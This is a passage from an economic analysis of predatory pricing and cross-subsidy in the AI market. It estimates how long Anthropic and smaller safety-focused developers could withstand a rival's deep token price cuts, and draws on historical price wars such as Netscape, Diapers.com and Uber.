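If the newcomer wins the first customer, it can charge the second just under $10, because the established company can't go lower. The newcomer can therefore afford to charge the first customer as little as $6. If the established company wins the first customer instead, the newcomer would need $16 from the second alone, so the established company can charge the second just under $16. That means it can afford to charge the first as little as $4. The established company therefore wins the first customer at just under $6, loses about $4 on that sale, and makes nearly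 $6 on the second customer. The newcomer never enters, even though it is more efficient. If entry cost $14 instead of $16, the newcomer would win both customers.

In AI, the entry cost is the cost of training, which a developer must pay again for each generation of models. But Fumagalli and Motta found that the strategy fails if the second customer alone is large enough to support the newcomer. In a market growing as fast as AI, next year's customers may well be worth more than this year's. The strategy also fails if the two customers buy together, or if the established company must charge them both the same price.

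### Subsidy without recoupment

In all of these theories, a company loses money now to earn more once its rivals are gone or have learned to keep away, but a cross-subsidised company may not need to wait until then for its return.

Suppose an assistant costs $10 a month per user to run, and its owner charges $7. If each user also brings in $5 of extra advertising profit, the owner gains $2 a month per user, whether or not any rival leaves. An equally efficient rival without an advertising business would lose $3 a month per user at the same price. In general, a company gains from selling below cost whenever the sale adds more profit to its other businesses than it loses on the sale itself. Profit from users who would have clicked on the same adverts without the assistant doesn't count.

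This is worse for the rival than predation, because the low price can last forever. The sceptics expected investors to support an efficient victim until prices recovered. If prices will never recover, investors who understand this will withdraw sooner than those who don't.

Cross-subsidy is also harder to call an abuse. Kaplow (2024) points out that every profitable explanation for costly conduct involves recoupment, including the innocent ones, because companies don't knowingly spend money unless they expect to get it back. Showing that Google recovers its losses on Gemini through search advertising would therefore tell us little about whether it wanted to exclude anyone. A legal test based on later price rises in the same market could miss the practice altogether. Crocioni and Karlinger (2022), in *Predation as a leveraging abuse*, note that courts and many economists have assumed that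 a predator loses money and earns it back in the same market.

A developer can also have reason to charge little at first that is unrelated to its other businesses. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a company that builds a product on one developer's model and gradually learns to use it better. When this learning is strong enough, the developer does best by charging a low fee early on, because a customer with that much experience of its model is likely to stay. The tactic works less well if customers can apply what they have learned to another model.

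### The food-delivery war in China

Chen (2026), in *Ecosystem Competition and Cross-Market Subsidization*, states the idea of subsidy without recoupment most directly, using Chinese food delivery as the example. Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me had about 95% of the market when JD.com, a large online retailer, entered in February 2025. JD.com offered subsidies of 4 to 8 yuan an order, which brought its prices down to 50–70% of what the other two charged. Meituan responded with larger subsidies. Chen cites an estimate that the industry lost more than 100 billion yuan, about $14 billion, in the first half of the year, and reports that none of the three companies had cut back six months after JD.com entered.

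Chen's explanation is that a delivery customer is worth more to these companies than the profit on a meal. Someone who orders lunch may later book a hotel through the same app, and past orders can help a lender judge who will repay a loan. In 2024, Meituan's operating margin was 36% on hotels and in-store services and 13% on delivery.

The idea is sound, but Chen's theorem should carry no weight. It holds that both companies will sell below cost forever once a customer's value elsewhere passes a certain threshold. The proof depends on a rule for the most profitable subsidy, and that rule doesn't follow from the equations Chen prints. For the company with other businesses, the condition that is supposed to determine the best subsidy is, in slightly simplified notation:

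−(1 − m) − ψ + δγV′ = 0

Here 1 − m is the company's market share, ψ is the value of an extra customer to its other businesses, δ and γ are positive numbers that measure patience and customers' responsiveness, and V′ is the change in the company's value when its rival gains share. Chen notes that V′ is negative. All three terms are then negative, so they can't add up to zero, and the company would do best to offer no subsidy. At least part of the problem is a sign error in the demand equation, which makes a company lose market share when it raises its own subsidy. Correcting the sign still doesn't produce Chen's rule.

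The facts fit the theorem poorly too. Meituan's 13% margin means its delivery business was profitable the year before JD.com arrived, whereas the theorem predicts continuing losses. An ordinary price war could also last six months, so JD.com's entry doesn't show that the subsidies are permanent. Chen calls the evidence suggestive, which seems fair. The episode does show that companies with other sources of profit will sometimes accept very large losses to compete for customers, and that an established company may match them instead of leaving.

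### What happened in real price wars

Court cases are a poor guide to how often predation happens. Bolton and colleagues describe a 1969 study by Roland Koller that found attempts at predation in seven of 23 cases, four of them successful. A later study, by Richard Zerbe and Donald Cooper, found predatory pricing in 27 of 40 cases. Both counted only disputes that reached court and left a useful record, so they missed victims who settled, sold out or gave in. Even the Standard Oil record is disputed. Dalton and Esposito (2007) re-examined it in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil* and found considerable evidence of the predatory pricing that McGee had failed to find.

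Better evidence comes from industries that left detailed records before predation was illegal. Scott Morton (1996), in *Entry and Predation*, studied the British shipping cartels that controlled routes to South Africa, India and the Far East between 1879 and 1929. In the 47 cases of attempted entry she collected, the cartels fought price wars against 14 entrants and generally admitted the others peacefully. A typical war lasted three months and cut prices by half.

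As the long-purse theory predicts, the cartels tended to fight the weaker entrants, especially lines less than five years old, which were unlikely to have built up much cash. Members of one cartel wrote to each other about punishing an entrant, the Strick line, by making it accept "unremunerative rates". But the time since a cartel's last war made no difference to whether it fought again, though it might have if the cartels had been fighting to maintain a reputation.

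Scott Morton had no detailed cost data, so she couldn't show that the cartels priced below cost. She counted a price as predatory if the cartel set it lower than it otherwise would have in order to make a rival leave. A young shipping line might also have been weak for reasons other than money. *Social Status, Entry and Predation* (Podolny and Scott Morton, 1999) found that the cartels were 40% less likely to prey on entrants whose owners had high social status. This may be because those owners had better connections, were trusted more or could raise funds more easily.

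The cartels also had advantages that an AI company would lack. They could legally pay one another to share the cost of a price war. They gave customers a rebate, usually 10%, months after shipping and only if they had stayed loyal in the meantime. A merchant who tried a new line stood to lose the rebate, which made it harder for new lines to enter and easier for the cartels to keep prices high.

Sugar provides a more direct test of pricing below cost. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied the American Sugar Refining Company (the Sugar Trust) between 1887 and 1914. Refiners need about 1.075 pounds of raw sugar to make a pound of refined sugar, and newspapers published both prices, so the economists could estimate the cost of each additional pound quite accurately. They found that the Trust sold below that cost after rivals entered. When the country's leading coffee roaster began refining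 sugar, the Trust also bought its way into the coffee business and used profits from sugar to fund a price war there.

More recent evidence also suggests that companies attack financially weak rivals. Judith Chevalier's 1995 study examined supermarket prices in American cities after chains had taken on heavy debt in leveraged buyouts, which are purchases of companies made largely with borrowed money. Prices rose where competing chains were also deeply in debt, but fell where they had less debt. Where prices fell, the indebted chains were more likely to leave the market. Josh Lerner's study of the disk-drive industry, as summarised by Scott Morton, found that financially healthy companies charged less for products that competed closely with those of financially constrained companies.

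Predation is the most natural explanation of this pattern, but debt could also have changed how the indebted companies set their own prices. Povel and Raith (2004) list theories in which debt makes a company compete more aggressively and others in which it does the opposite. The link Chevalier found between lower prices and exit supports predation, though a chain may also leave a city because it was badly run.

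### What an AI case would need

Bolton and colleagues set five conditions for financial predation. The victim must depend on outside money, and the supply of that money must depend on its early results. The price war must damage those results enough to threaten the victim's survival. The predator must know that the victim depends on outside money, and must have enough cash or much better access to credit.

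Anthropic depends on investors, and rivals can see this in its public filings. Alphabet and Meta could probably borrow more cheaply, even though their own investment is using up their cash. It is less clear that a price war would do enough damage to drive Anthropic out of the market. Anthropic still finds customers for Opus 5.5, although its output tokens cost nearly five times as much as those of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. A subsidised model hurts Anthropic most when customers think it is about as good as Anthropic's own.

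Raising prices after a price war would be difficult, partly because companies that host open-weight models would limit any increase. The company that paid for the war would also have to share the benefit with its remaining rivals. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon would all gain if Google alone paid for a price war that removed Anthropic. In the earlier example, one other survivor taking half of the extra profit was enough to make the war unprofitable. Each company would therefore prefer that another pay for it.

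A company can sustain a subsidy without recouping it through higher prices later, however many rivals survive, if the customer is worth enough to its other businesses. That value depends heavily on who the customer is. Someone chatting with Meta's assistant may see more adverts. A software company buying tokens to run inside its own product sees none, so advertising gives Meta little reason to keep subsidising it. A cloud company might have a better reason, if cheap tokens persuade the same customer to rent the rest of its computing there. A developer that sells mainly to businesses therefore has less to fear from subsidies funded by advertising than from a cloud company that uses AI to win larger contracts.

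## How long could safety-focused developers survive a price war?

If Google cut its AI prices by 80% and Anthropic matched the cut in full, Anthropic could cover its losses for about three years. It would have little reason to match in full and could last much longer if it didn't. The bigger danger is that a price war would stop its sales from growing when it has agreed to pay for far more computing than it uses now.

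### What Anthropic earns and holds

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second. It still went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company attributed the loss to $5 billion spent on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts, and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

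The donation charges used no cash. Excluding them and the cost of shares given to employees, Anthropic made an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue, or about $2.5 billion. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss arose because notes it had issued gained value as the company did.

At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan. In November it went public at $83 a share, above the expected range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026)). The sale raised $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Anthropic received at most that amount, because existing shareholders planned to sell some of their own shares alongside it (Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)).

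### An 80% price cut

Bill Maris, the founder of Google's venture capital arm, asked on the All-In podcast how OpenAI and Anthropic would respond if Google cut token prices by another 80%. The Chinese technology site 极客公园 reported his question in *AI巨头的“Token补贴大战”，快打完了吗？* (2026).

In the simplest case, Anthropic matches the cut on everything it sells, and its customers use exactly as much as before. Its quarterly revenue falls to a fifth of $16.96 billion, or $3.4 billion. Its adjusted costs stay at $14.4 billion, so it loses $11 billion a quarter:

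14.4 − 3.4 = 11.0

146.6 / 11.0 = 13.3 quarters

Adjusted profit has been a reasonable guide to cash flow so far, though the two are not the same. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's adjusted profit was $1.62 billion and its free cash flow was about $3.45 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

The table shows what happens under other assumptions. Every row starts with $146.6 billion and leaves out the money from the share sale. Amounts are in billions of dollars per quarter.

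| Anthropic's response | Revenue | Costs | Loss | Quarters until the money runs out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches in full, with use and costs unchanged | 3.4 | 14.4 | 11.0 | 13 |
| Matches in full, and use triples at a low serving cost | 10.2 | 19.5 | 9.3 | 16 |
| Matches in full, and use triples at a higher serving cost | 10.2 | 22.9 | 12.7 | 12 |
| Cuts prices by 30% and loses a fifth of its use | 9.5 | 13.9 | 4.4 | 33 |
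| Matches in full, and pays for the computing it has ordered | 3.4 | 22.0 | 18.6 | 8 |
| Cuts by 30%, loses a fifth of its use, and pays for the computing it has ordered | 9.5 | 21.5 | 12.0 | 12 |

Lower prices usually increase use, but extra use helps only if it brings in more than it costs to serve. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of the year, Kahn reported, which is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. After an 80% price cut, use that once brought in a dollar would bring in 20 cents and still cost 15 cents to serve, leaving 5 cents for everything else. Tripling use, as in the second row, therefore reduces the loss by less than $2 billion. If serving costs 25 cents, as in the third row, every extra customer increases the loss.

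The true cost could be higher or lower than 20 cents. Kahn puts computing for research at a further $9.7 billion. But Tully puts all computing in the second quarter at $5.6 billion, which would leave $6.5 billion of Kahn's total for the first quarter, slightly more than Anthropic's entire operating costs in those three months. At least one of these figures must therefore cover something different from its description. Anthropic might also have to rent computing at short notice, at a higher price, to serve the extra customers.

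Anthropic would do much better not to match the price cuts in full. If it cut prices by 30% and lost a fifth of its use, it could last more than eight years. Even if it kept its prices unchanged and half of its use disappeared, it would lose only $4.7 billion a quarter. On these figures, Anthropic would have to lose about 94% of its use before matching in full became cheaper, although customers who left might be hard to win back.

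Matching rivals' prices in full would probably force Anthropic to stop working on leading models long before it put the company out of business. At a serving cost of 15 cents, Anthropic would have about $850 million a quarter left for everything else, on which it now spends nearly $12 billion. It could survive on that only by giving up most of its research, which counts as exit. Its managers would probably give up the research while they still had enough money to do so in an orderly way.

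### The computing it has already ordered

The assumption that costs stay the same is too generous. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. Tully found that 70% by value of the large contracts in Anthropic's first filing were non-cancellable. Sacra estimates that $69.8 billion in payments is due in the 12 months after September, or about $17.5 billion a quarter. That is more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and far more than the roughly $9.9 billion it spent on computing in that quarter.

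If those payments replaced the existing computing bill, Anthropic's quarterly costs would rise to about $22 billion. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the company would lose $5 billion a quarter even without cutting prices. It would need about 30% more revenue to break even, which is a smaller increase than it achieved between the second and third quarters. Anthropic told investors, in a passage Kahn quotes, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". A price war could therefore hurt the company badly by slowing its growth, even if it lost no customers.

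Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. About 80% of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay by usage. In June, it had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to earn, less than one quarter's sales. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who accept fixed minimum payments over several years.

How much the commitments matter depends on the price of computing. During a shortage, Anthropic might be able to resell unwanted capacity for at least what it paid, if its contracts allow that. If token prices fell because chips had become plentiful, it would be paying the old, higher prices for capacity that nobody else wanted, while its revenue fell.

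### Would investors keep paying?

The share sale would add up to seven quarters in the simplest case, and about four if Anthropic also had to pay for the computing it has ordered. Investors were keen to buy the shares, which closed 17% above the sale price on their first day, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). But Anthropic's revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, and investors might be less keen if it had just fallen by 80%.

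Shareholders who change their minds can sell their shares, but they can't take back money that Anthropic already has. This makes Anthropic harder to deprive of funding than the start-up in Bolton and Scharfstein's theory, which needed new funding after its first bad year. A collapse in the share price would still do some damage. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, at a cost of about $1.1 billion in the third quarter, and it might have to replace some of this share-based pay with cash to keep its staff.

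Some of Anthropic's suppliers also lend it money. The chip supplier Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. At 9%, $1 billion of rent would become a debt of about $1.56 billion after five years. The notes would help Anthropic through a short price war but make a long one more expensive.

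### Why customers might stay

Whether Anthropic can avoid matching rivals' price cuts depends on how many customers would leave if it kept its prices higher. Businesses care about the cost of a finished task, and the price of tokens is only part of that cost.

Say an engineering team pays $2 per task for a model that succeeds 90% of the time, and a rival model costs 40 cents and succeeds 75% of the time. If an engineer spends $15 worth of time fixing each failure, the first model costs $3.50 per task including those fixes, and the second costs $4.15. The team should stay with the first model even though the second is 80% cheaper. But if the second model's success rate rises to 80%, its cost falls to $3.40 and the team should switch. A large price gap can make little difference for months, and then a small improvement in the cheaper model can make many customers want to switch at about the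 same time.

OpenAI's 80% price cut to Luna, its small model, was a limited test of how well Anthropic could withstand a price war. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) noted that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Anthropic came nowhere near cutting prices that much across its whole range. It lost $600 million to price reductions and discounts, only 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue, and its sales still grew by 47%. A similar cut to Google's best models would be a much harder test, because they compete with the models that businesses pay Anthropic the most for.

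Many businesses also multi-home, which means they use several competing products at once. A company that already has accounts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can move some of its work to the cheapest within hours. Anthropic can therefore lose sales quickly without losing customers, and can win them back just as quickly with a better model. Multi-homing makes a price war more harmful to the victim, but it also makes winning less profitable because the winner will find it hard to raise prices afterwards.

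*美AI巨头为抢客户大打价格战*, a 2026 article by 凤凰网科技, relays a Wall Street Journal report that start-up founders were playing AI companies off against each other. Some collected more than $3 million in computing and token credits, about as much as a typical American start-up raises in its first substantial funding round. Google Cloud alone offered up to $500,000 in credits. Each supplier hopes that start-ups will build their products around its tools and find it costly to switch later.

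Larger customers that switch have to test a new model, rewrite instructions, and get approval from security and legal staff. Rijo reports that customers who were already buying from Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September. That makes a mass departure unlikely, although losses in the last few months might not show up in a year-long comparison. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million with Anthropic in the past year, so a rival could do a lot of damage by offering discounts to just those companies.

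### OpenAI's recovery

OpenAI's gains in 2026 suggest that business customers are less loyal than Anthropic's growth implies. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in Ramp's data (Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026)). But GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in March, matched Anthropic's products in many areas, according to 凤凰网科技. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reported that by October OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic.

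Anthropic's quarterly growth had meanwhile slowed from 144% to 47%. Mowshowitz attributes much of its difficulty to quality: users disliked several versions of its Opus model, its more powerful Fable model raised concerns about how long Anthropic kept customers' data, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Businesses may also use less AI in the summer. OpenAI improved its models and cut its prices in the same months, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The episode does suggest that Anthropic can charge more only while its models are better.

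OpenAI might be in more trouble than Anthropic if Google started a price war. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That would cover almost six years of the gap between its 2025 revenue and costs, but its spending is unlikely to have stayed at the 2025 level. Before Anthropic's listing, PitchBook (2026) estimated that OpenAI had 16 cents of annualised revenue for each dollar of capital, compared with 37 cents for Anthropic. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to do so next year.

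If OpenAI ran short of money first, some of its customers would probably move to Anthropic. That would strengthen Anthropic, and Google would have to keep its prices low for longer to drive it out of the market.

### What the cut would cost Google

The cost of a price war to Google depends on how much AI it sells. Suppose businesses and subscribers pay it $5 billion a quarter for Gemini. If use stayed the same, an 80% price cut would cost Google $4 billion a quarter, or about 3% of Alphabet's revenue. Over the 13 quarters that Anthropic could last in the simplest case, Google would give up about $53 billion, while Anthropic would use up $146.6 billion. Alphabet could afford its loss, although it would need to borrow more or invest less while its free cash flow was negative.

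At a 10% discount rate, Google would need about $6 billion a year in extra profit, forever, to make up for those losses. That is conceivable, given that Anthropic's sales are running at $68 billion a year. But Google would have to be sure of success, and the other surviving developers would share the benefit.

Google would also need enough chips. If half of Anthropic's usage moved to Gemini, Google would have to find the computing capacity to serve it during a chip shortage.

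Google's largest cost in a price war could be the damage to its own investment in Anthropic. Alphabet doesn't disclose the size of its stake, but figures in *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) imply that its holdings in private companies were worth about $125 billion in total. If Anthropic accounted for most of that, bankrupting Anthropic would cost Google more than the price cuts would. Google would also lose a customer that has agreed to spend at least $121.3 billion on its cloud, or about $16.5 billion a year.

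### Rivals that own and supply Anthropic

Amazon has even more to lose from a price war, which gives it a strong reason not to start one. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum of $110 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. If a price war halved Anthropic's value, Amazon's holding would fall by about $119 billion.

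A minority stake in Anthropic discourages an all-out price war much more than it discourages ordinary competition. Anthropic's agreements cap Google's holding at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%. If Google wins $1 of profit from Anthropic, it keeps the whole dollar and loses no more than about 15 cents through its stake, so it still wants Anthropic's customers. In an all-out price war, most of the money Anthropic loses goes to customers through lower prices, so Google gains little to offset the fall in the value of its shares. American antitrust officials once proposed making Google sell its AI investments, which would have removed this restraint.

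Google and Amazon could also hurt Anthropic more cheaply by limiting its computing power. Similarly, a railway that owns a coal mine can harm a rival mine by charging more to carry its coal or by refusing to carry it. Economists call this foreclosure, which means cutting a rival off from customers or an input it needs.

If Google supplied a fifth of Anthropic's computing and then withdrew it, replacing it at twice the price would raise Anthropic's costs by about $2 billion a quarter and eliminate most of its adjusted profit. Google might lose nothing, since during a shortage it could use the chips for Gemini or rent them to someone else. It would lose far more by cutting its own prices.

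SpaceX, which owns xAI, has the clearest opportunity to cut off a rival's computing. Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Ending it would be expensive for SpaceX until it found another customer. Cape Fear Advisors put the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment at 63% of SpaceX's revenue. That gives SpaceX a good reason to keep Anthropic as a customer, but the reason would be weaker if xAI needed the chips or other buyers were waiting.

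According to Rijo's account of the contracts, Google can also make $30 billion of funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. The public versions of the contracts leave these targets out. A price war could cause Anthropic to miss them, and Google could then be both the rival that reduced Anthropic's revenue and the investor that withheld money because of it. In Bolton and Scharfstein's theory, the rival and the investor are separate companies, and the rival has to guess how the investor will react.

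There is no sign that Google negotiated the targets for this purpose. Investors often release money in stages, and a supplier has good reason to check that a customer can pay before building data centres for it. Google's existing contracts presumably oblige it to deliver the computing Anthropic has ordered. Google would have the most power when Anthropic wanted more computing, since it could then refuse, delay or charge a higher price.

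Anthropic has spread its orders among Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and several smaller suppliers, so no single supplier could easily shut it down. It is also starting to buy chips for dedicated data centres that other companies operate. These purchases will make Anthropic less dependent on its rivals, but they add to the fixed costs that make a price war dangerous.

Losing Google or Amazon would hurt Anthropic in other ways. PitchBook describes them as both Anthropic's largest investors and the largest sources of its revenue, because they sell its models to their own cloud customers. Either could recommend its own model first, or include that model in a wider discount, without changing a published price.

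### Developers with little to sell

Smaller companies have much less time. A safety-focused start-up with $100 million in annual revenue, $150 million in annual costs and $200 million in the bank could last four years at current prices. If it matched an 80% price cut, its annual loss would rise from $50 million to $130 million, and it would run out of money in about 18 months. It would also find it harder than Anthropic to raise more money or persuade customers to pay extra.

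A price war can't reduce the revenue of a company that sells nothing. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan to sell no products until it had built a safe superintelligence. Cheaper tokens also lower the cost of any AI that its researchers buy.

A developer with no products to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, depends entirely on investors believing that it will eventually earn a great deal. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025. If a price war convinced investors that even the best models would never make much profit, they might refuse to fund it again. The cost of computing and researchers is a more immediate threat to it than the price of tokens. Meta hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross, in 2025, and can keep using advertising profits to outbid it for staff whatever happens to AI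 prices.

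## What happened when earlier technology platforms gave products away?

Large technology companies have often sold a product at a loss, or given it away, while competing with a smaller company that relied on that product for its income. The smaller companies that failed were mostly short of money or had trouble reaching customers for reasons other than price. Companies with enough money and a product that people sought out tended to survive. Dropbox, which sells online storage, is still in business more than a decade after Google cut the price of a competing plan by 80%.

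The table covers seven cases. Companies rarely publish the loss on a single product, so most of the amounts are rough or missing.

| Contest | Who paid, and the known loss | Other pressure | How it ended | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's Internet Explorer against Netscape | Windows sales; over $100m a year in development | Exclusive contracts, Windows design, pressure on Apple | AOL bought Netscape | Still free, but little improvement for five years |
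| Amazon against Quidsi (Diapers.com) | Amazon's other sales; "willing" to lose $200m in a month | Free Prime membership | Amazon bought Quidsi | Smaller discounts; site closed in 2017 |
| Uber against Sidecar | Uber's investors; billions across all its markets | Alleged fake ride requests | Sidecar closed | Higher fares |
| Uber against Didi in China | Investors on both sides; about $2bn for Uber | Blocked accounts on WeChat | Uber sold its Chinese business to Didi | Smaller subsidies, higher fares |
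| Microsoft's Teams against Slack | Office sales; unknown | Bundling, limited interoperability | Salesforce bought Slack | Teams got a separate price |
| Apple Music against Spotify | iPhone sales; unknown | App Store commission and rules | Spotify stayed independent | Both raised prices |
| Google Drive against Dropbox | Search advertising; unknown | A place on Android phones | Dropbox stayed independent | Much more storage for the same money |

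### Free with Windows, free with Office

Three-quarters of internet users adopted Netscape's Navigator web browser within four months of its release in December 1994, according to *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026). Microsoft's first two versions of Internet Explorer were poor. The third, released in 1996, was still slightly inferior to Navigator, but Microsoft included it free with Windows and also gave it away to people with other kinds of computer.

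From 1995 Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year developing a browser that it didn't charge for. "Our business model works even if all Internet software is free," Bill Gates said, pointing out that Microsoft was still selling operating systems. Its rival Netscape had no such income. Microsoft also wanted to protect Windows. Programs that ran inside a browser could run on any computer, so a popular browser from another company could make Windows less necessary.

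Besides giving Internet Explorer away, Microsoft signed contracts with 14 of the 15 largest internet access providers in North America. The providers agreed to promote Internet Explorer and to limit how often they supplied Navigator, typically to 25% of shipments. Microsoft also put browser code in the same files as Windows code, so that deleting the browser would cripple the computer.

Microsoft's experience on Apple's Mac computers is the clearest sign that giving a browser away was not enough. Internet Explorer was free on the Mac too, but Apple had made Navigator the default browser. In June 1997 Gates called Apple's chief executive to ask how they should announce the end of Microsoft Office for the Mac, a product Apple could hardly do without. Within a month Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer the default.

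In 2001 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Microsoft's exclusive contracts, its mixing of code and its deal with Apple were all illegal. But the court found no grounds to punish Microsoft for giving the browser away, or even for paying access providers to switch their subscribers to it, because the judges held that even a monopolist may make customers an attractive offer.

At trial, the government argued that Microsoft recovered its browser losses immediately by preserving its Windows profits, and so had no need to raise browser prices later. The trial judge did not find Microsoft liable for predatory pricing, and the government dropped the argument on appeal. The appeals court therefore never decided whether preserving profits on one product counts as recouping losses on another, which is the question that matters most for cross-subsidised AI.

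The ruling also came too late for Netscape, which had made Navigator free in January 1998 and agreed that November to sell itself to AOL, then the leading American internet provider. Microsoft paid AOL $750 million in 2003 to settle a lawsuit over the damage to Netscape.

Internet Explorer stayed free after Microsoft's victory, but its quality suffered. Microsoft released version 6 in 2001 and took five years to release the next major version. Firefox, which grew out of code that Netscape had published, arrived in 2004. Google's Chrome, which was also free and was funded by Google's advertising, overtook Internet Explorer around 2012.

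Slack, a workplace messaging service, also faced Microsoft two decades later. Microsoft launched Teams in 2017 and charged Office subscribers nothing extra for it. Slack's standard plan cost $6.67 per person a month, so a company with 1,000 employees could save about $80,000 a year by using Teams instead. By late 2019 Teams had 20 million daily users and Slack had 12 million.

Price was only part of Teams' appeal. buckleyPLANET's *Slack Built the Better Chat, and Teams Won Anyway* (2026), by a writer on workplace software, credits bundling but also the meetings feature in Teams and a design that IT departments trusted. Slack's revenue still grew by 43% in the year to January 2021, and the business software company Salesforce bought it for $27.7 billion that July.

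Slack complained to the European Commission, the EU's competition authority, in July 2020. The Commission opened an investigation in 2023 and judged Microsoft's first concessions insufficient, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Microsoft’s Teams pledges satisfy EU commission* (2025). In September 2025, the Commission accepted Microsoft's promise to sell Office without Teams at a lower price. Newsday reported that the commitments would last up to 10 years and spare Microsoft a possible fine. As Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* noted, the Commission's concerns were preliminary, so it never formally decided that Microsoft had broken the law.

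The settlement came five years after the complaint and four years after Slack had lost its independence. By then Microsoft had begun selling Teams separately to new business customers for $5.25 a month. A product that had once been free now had a price, but regulatory pressure was a more likely reason than a lack of competition.

### Price wars over diapers and taxi rides

Amazon's price war against Quidsi, the owner of Diapers.com, is the best example of a price war that weakened a rival. The evidence comes from a 2020 report by the majority staff of a U.S. House subcommittee, which obtained Amazon's internal documents. Amazon executives called Diapers.com their "#1 short term competitor" and decided they had to match its prices "no matter what the cost". They offered parents 30% back on diapers and a free year of Prime, Amazon's delivery membership. One executive wrote that Quidsi already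 expected to lose a lot of money over the next few years, and that the offer would make those losses worse.

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, testified that the company had only followed Quidsi's prices. The documents include a plan to lead on price.

The House report supports the claim that Amazon was willing to lose $200 million on diapers in a single month, but not the common claim that it actually lost that much. Stacy Mitchell of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a frequent critic of Amazon, estimated that it lost perhaps as much as $100 million over the whole campaign. She gave the estimate at a workshop held by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, and it appears in the FTC's *Competition Snuffed Out* (2024). The true figure is uncertain, but even $100 million would be a lot to spend on fighting a company that Amazon then bought for $545 million,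 according to GeekWire.

Amazon hoped to earn some of the money back from the same families. It found that new customers whose first order included diapers spent $292 in their first year, compared with $91 for the average new customer. At a profit margin of 5%, the extra $201 in revenue would have been worth about $10 per customer, and new parents probably spend more than average wherever they shop. Unless those customers stayed for many years, the campaign made much more sense if it also removed Quidsi as a competitor.

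Amazon bought Quidsi in November 2010. By the end of 2012 it had cut its main diaper discount for members from 30% to 20%, and in 2017 it closed Diapers.com, saying the business wasn't profitable. McGee had treated buying a rival and fighting a price war as alternatives. Amazon did both, and the price war probably made Quidsi's owners more willing to sell. McGee was also right about skilled managers. Marc Lore, who co-founded Quidsi, started another online retailer, Jet.com, and sold it to Walmart for $3.3 billion in 2016.

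Investors funded Uber's low fares, since the company had no older business to draw on. Sidecar, a San Francisco start-up, began offering rides in drivers' own cars in 2012, a year before Uber did. It won 10–15% of the market in some cities. It closed in December 2015 and sold its assets to General Motors, according to Competition Policy International.

Sidecar sued Uber in 2018, alleging that it had charged passengers less than its variable costs in the cities where the two competed. It also alleged that Uber staff had requested rides on rival apps, then cancelled before the driver arrived or used the trip to recruit the driver. Uber replied that it was a latecomer competing with taxis, and that low fares were a legitimate way to win business in a new market. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2020) sets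 out both positions.

The judge dismissed that version of the case because Sidecar hadn't explained why Lyft, the other large ride-hailing company, couldn't respond if Uber restricted its rides to raise fares. Sidecar added an explanation, and just over three months later the court's *Order Regarding Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2020) let the case proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so neither order is evidence that they were. Sidecar gave up the claim for good in August 2021. Bloomberg Law's *Uber Appears to Settle Last Major Antitrust Challenge by a Rival* (2021) described this as an apparent settlement. As with the Sacramento cable company, no court decided whether the low prices had driven the rival out.

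Lyft's survival is more informative than the lawsuit. Lyft faced the same fares as Sidecar but had raised far more money. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who spoke at the FTC workshop, pointed out that Juno and Via, two other apps with much less funding than Uber, also lost out in New York, while Lyft kept about a third of the market in most American cities. The long-purse theory predicts this pattern.

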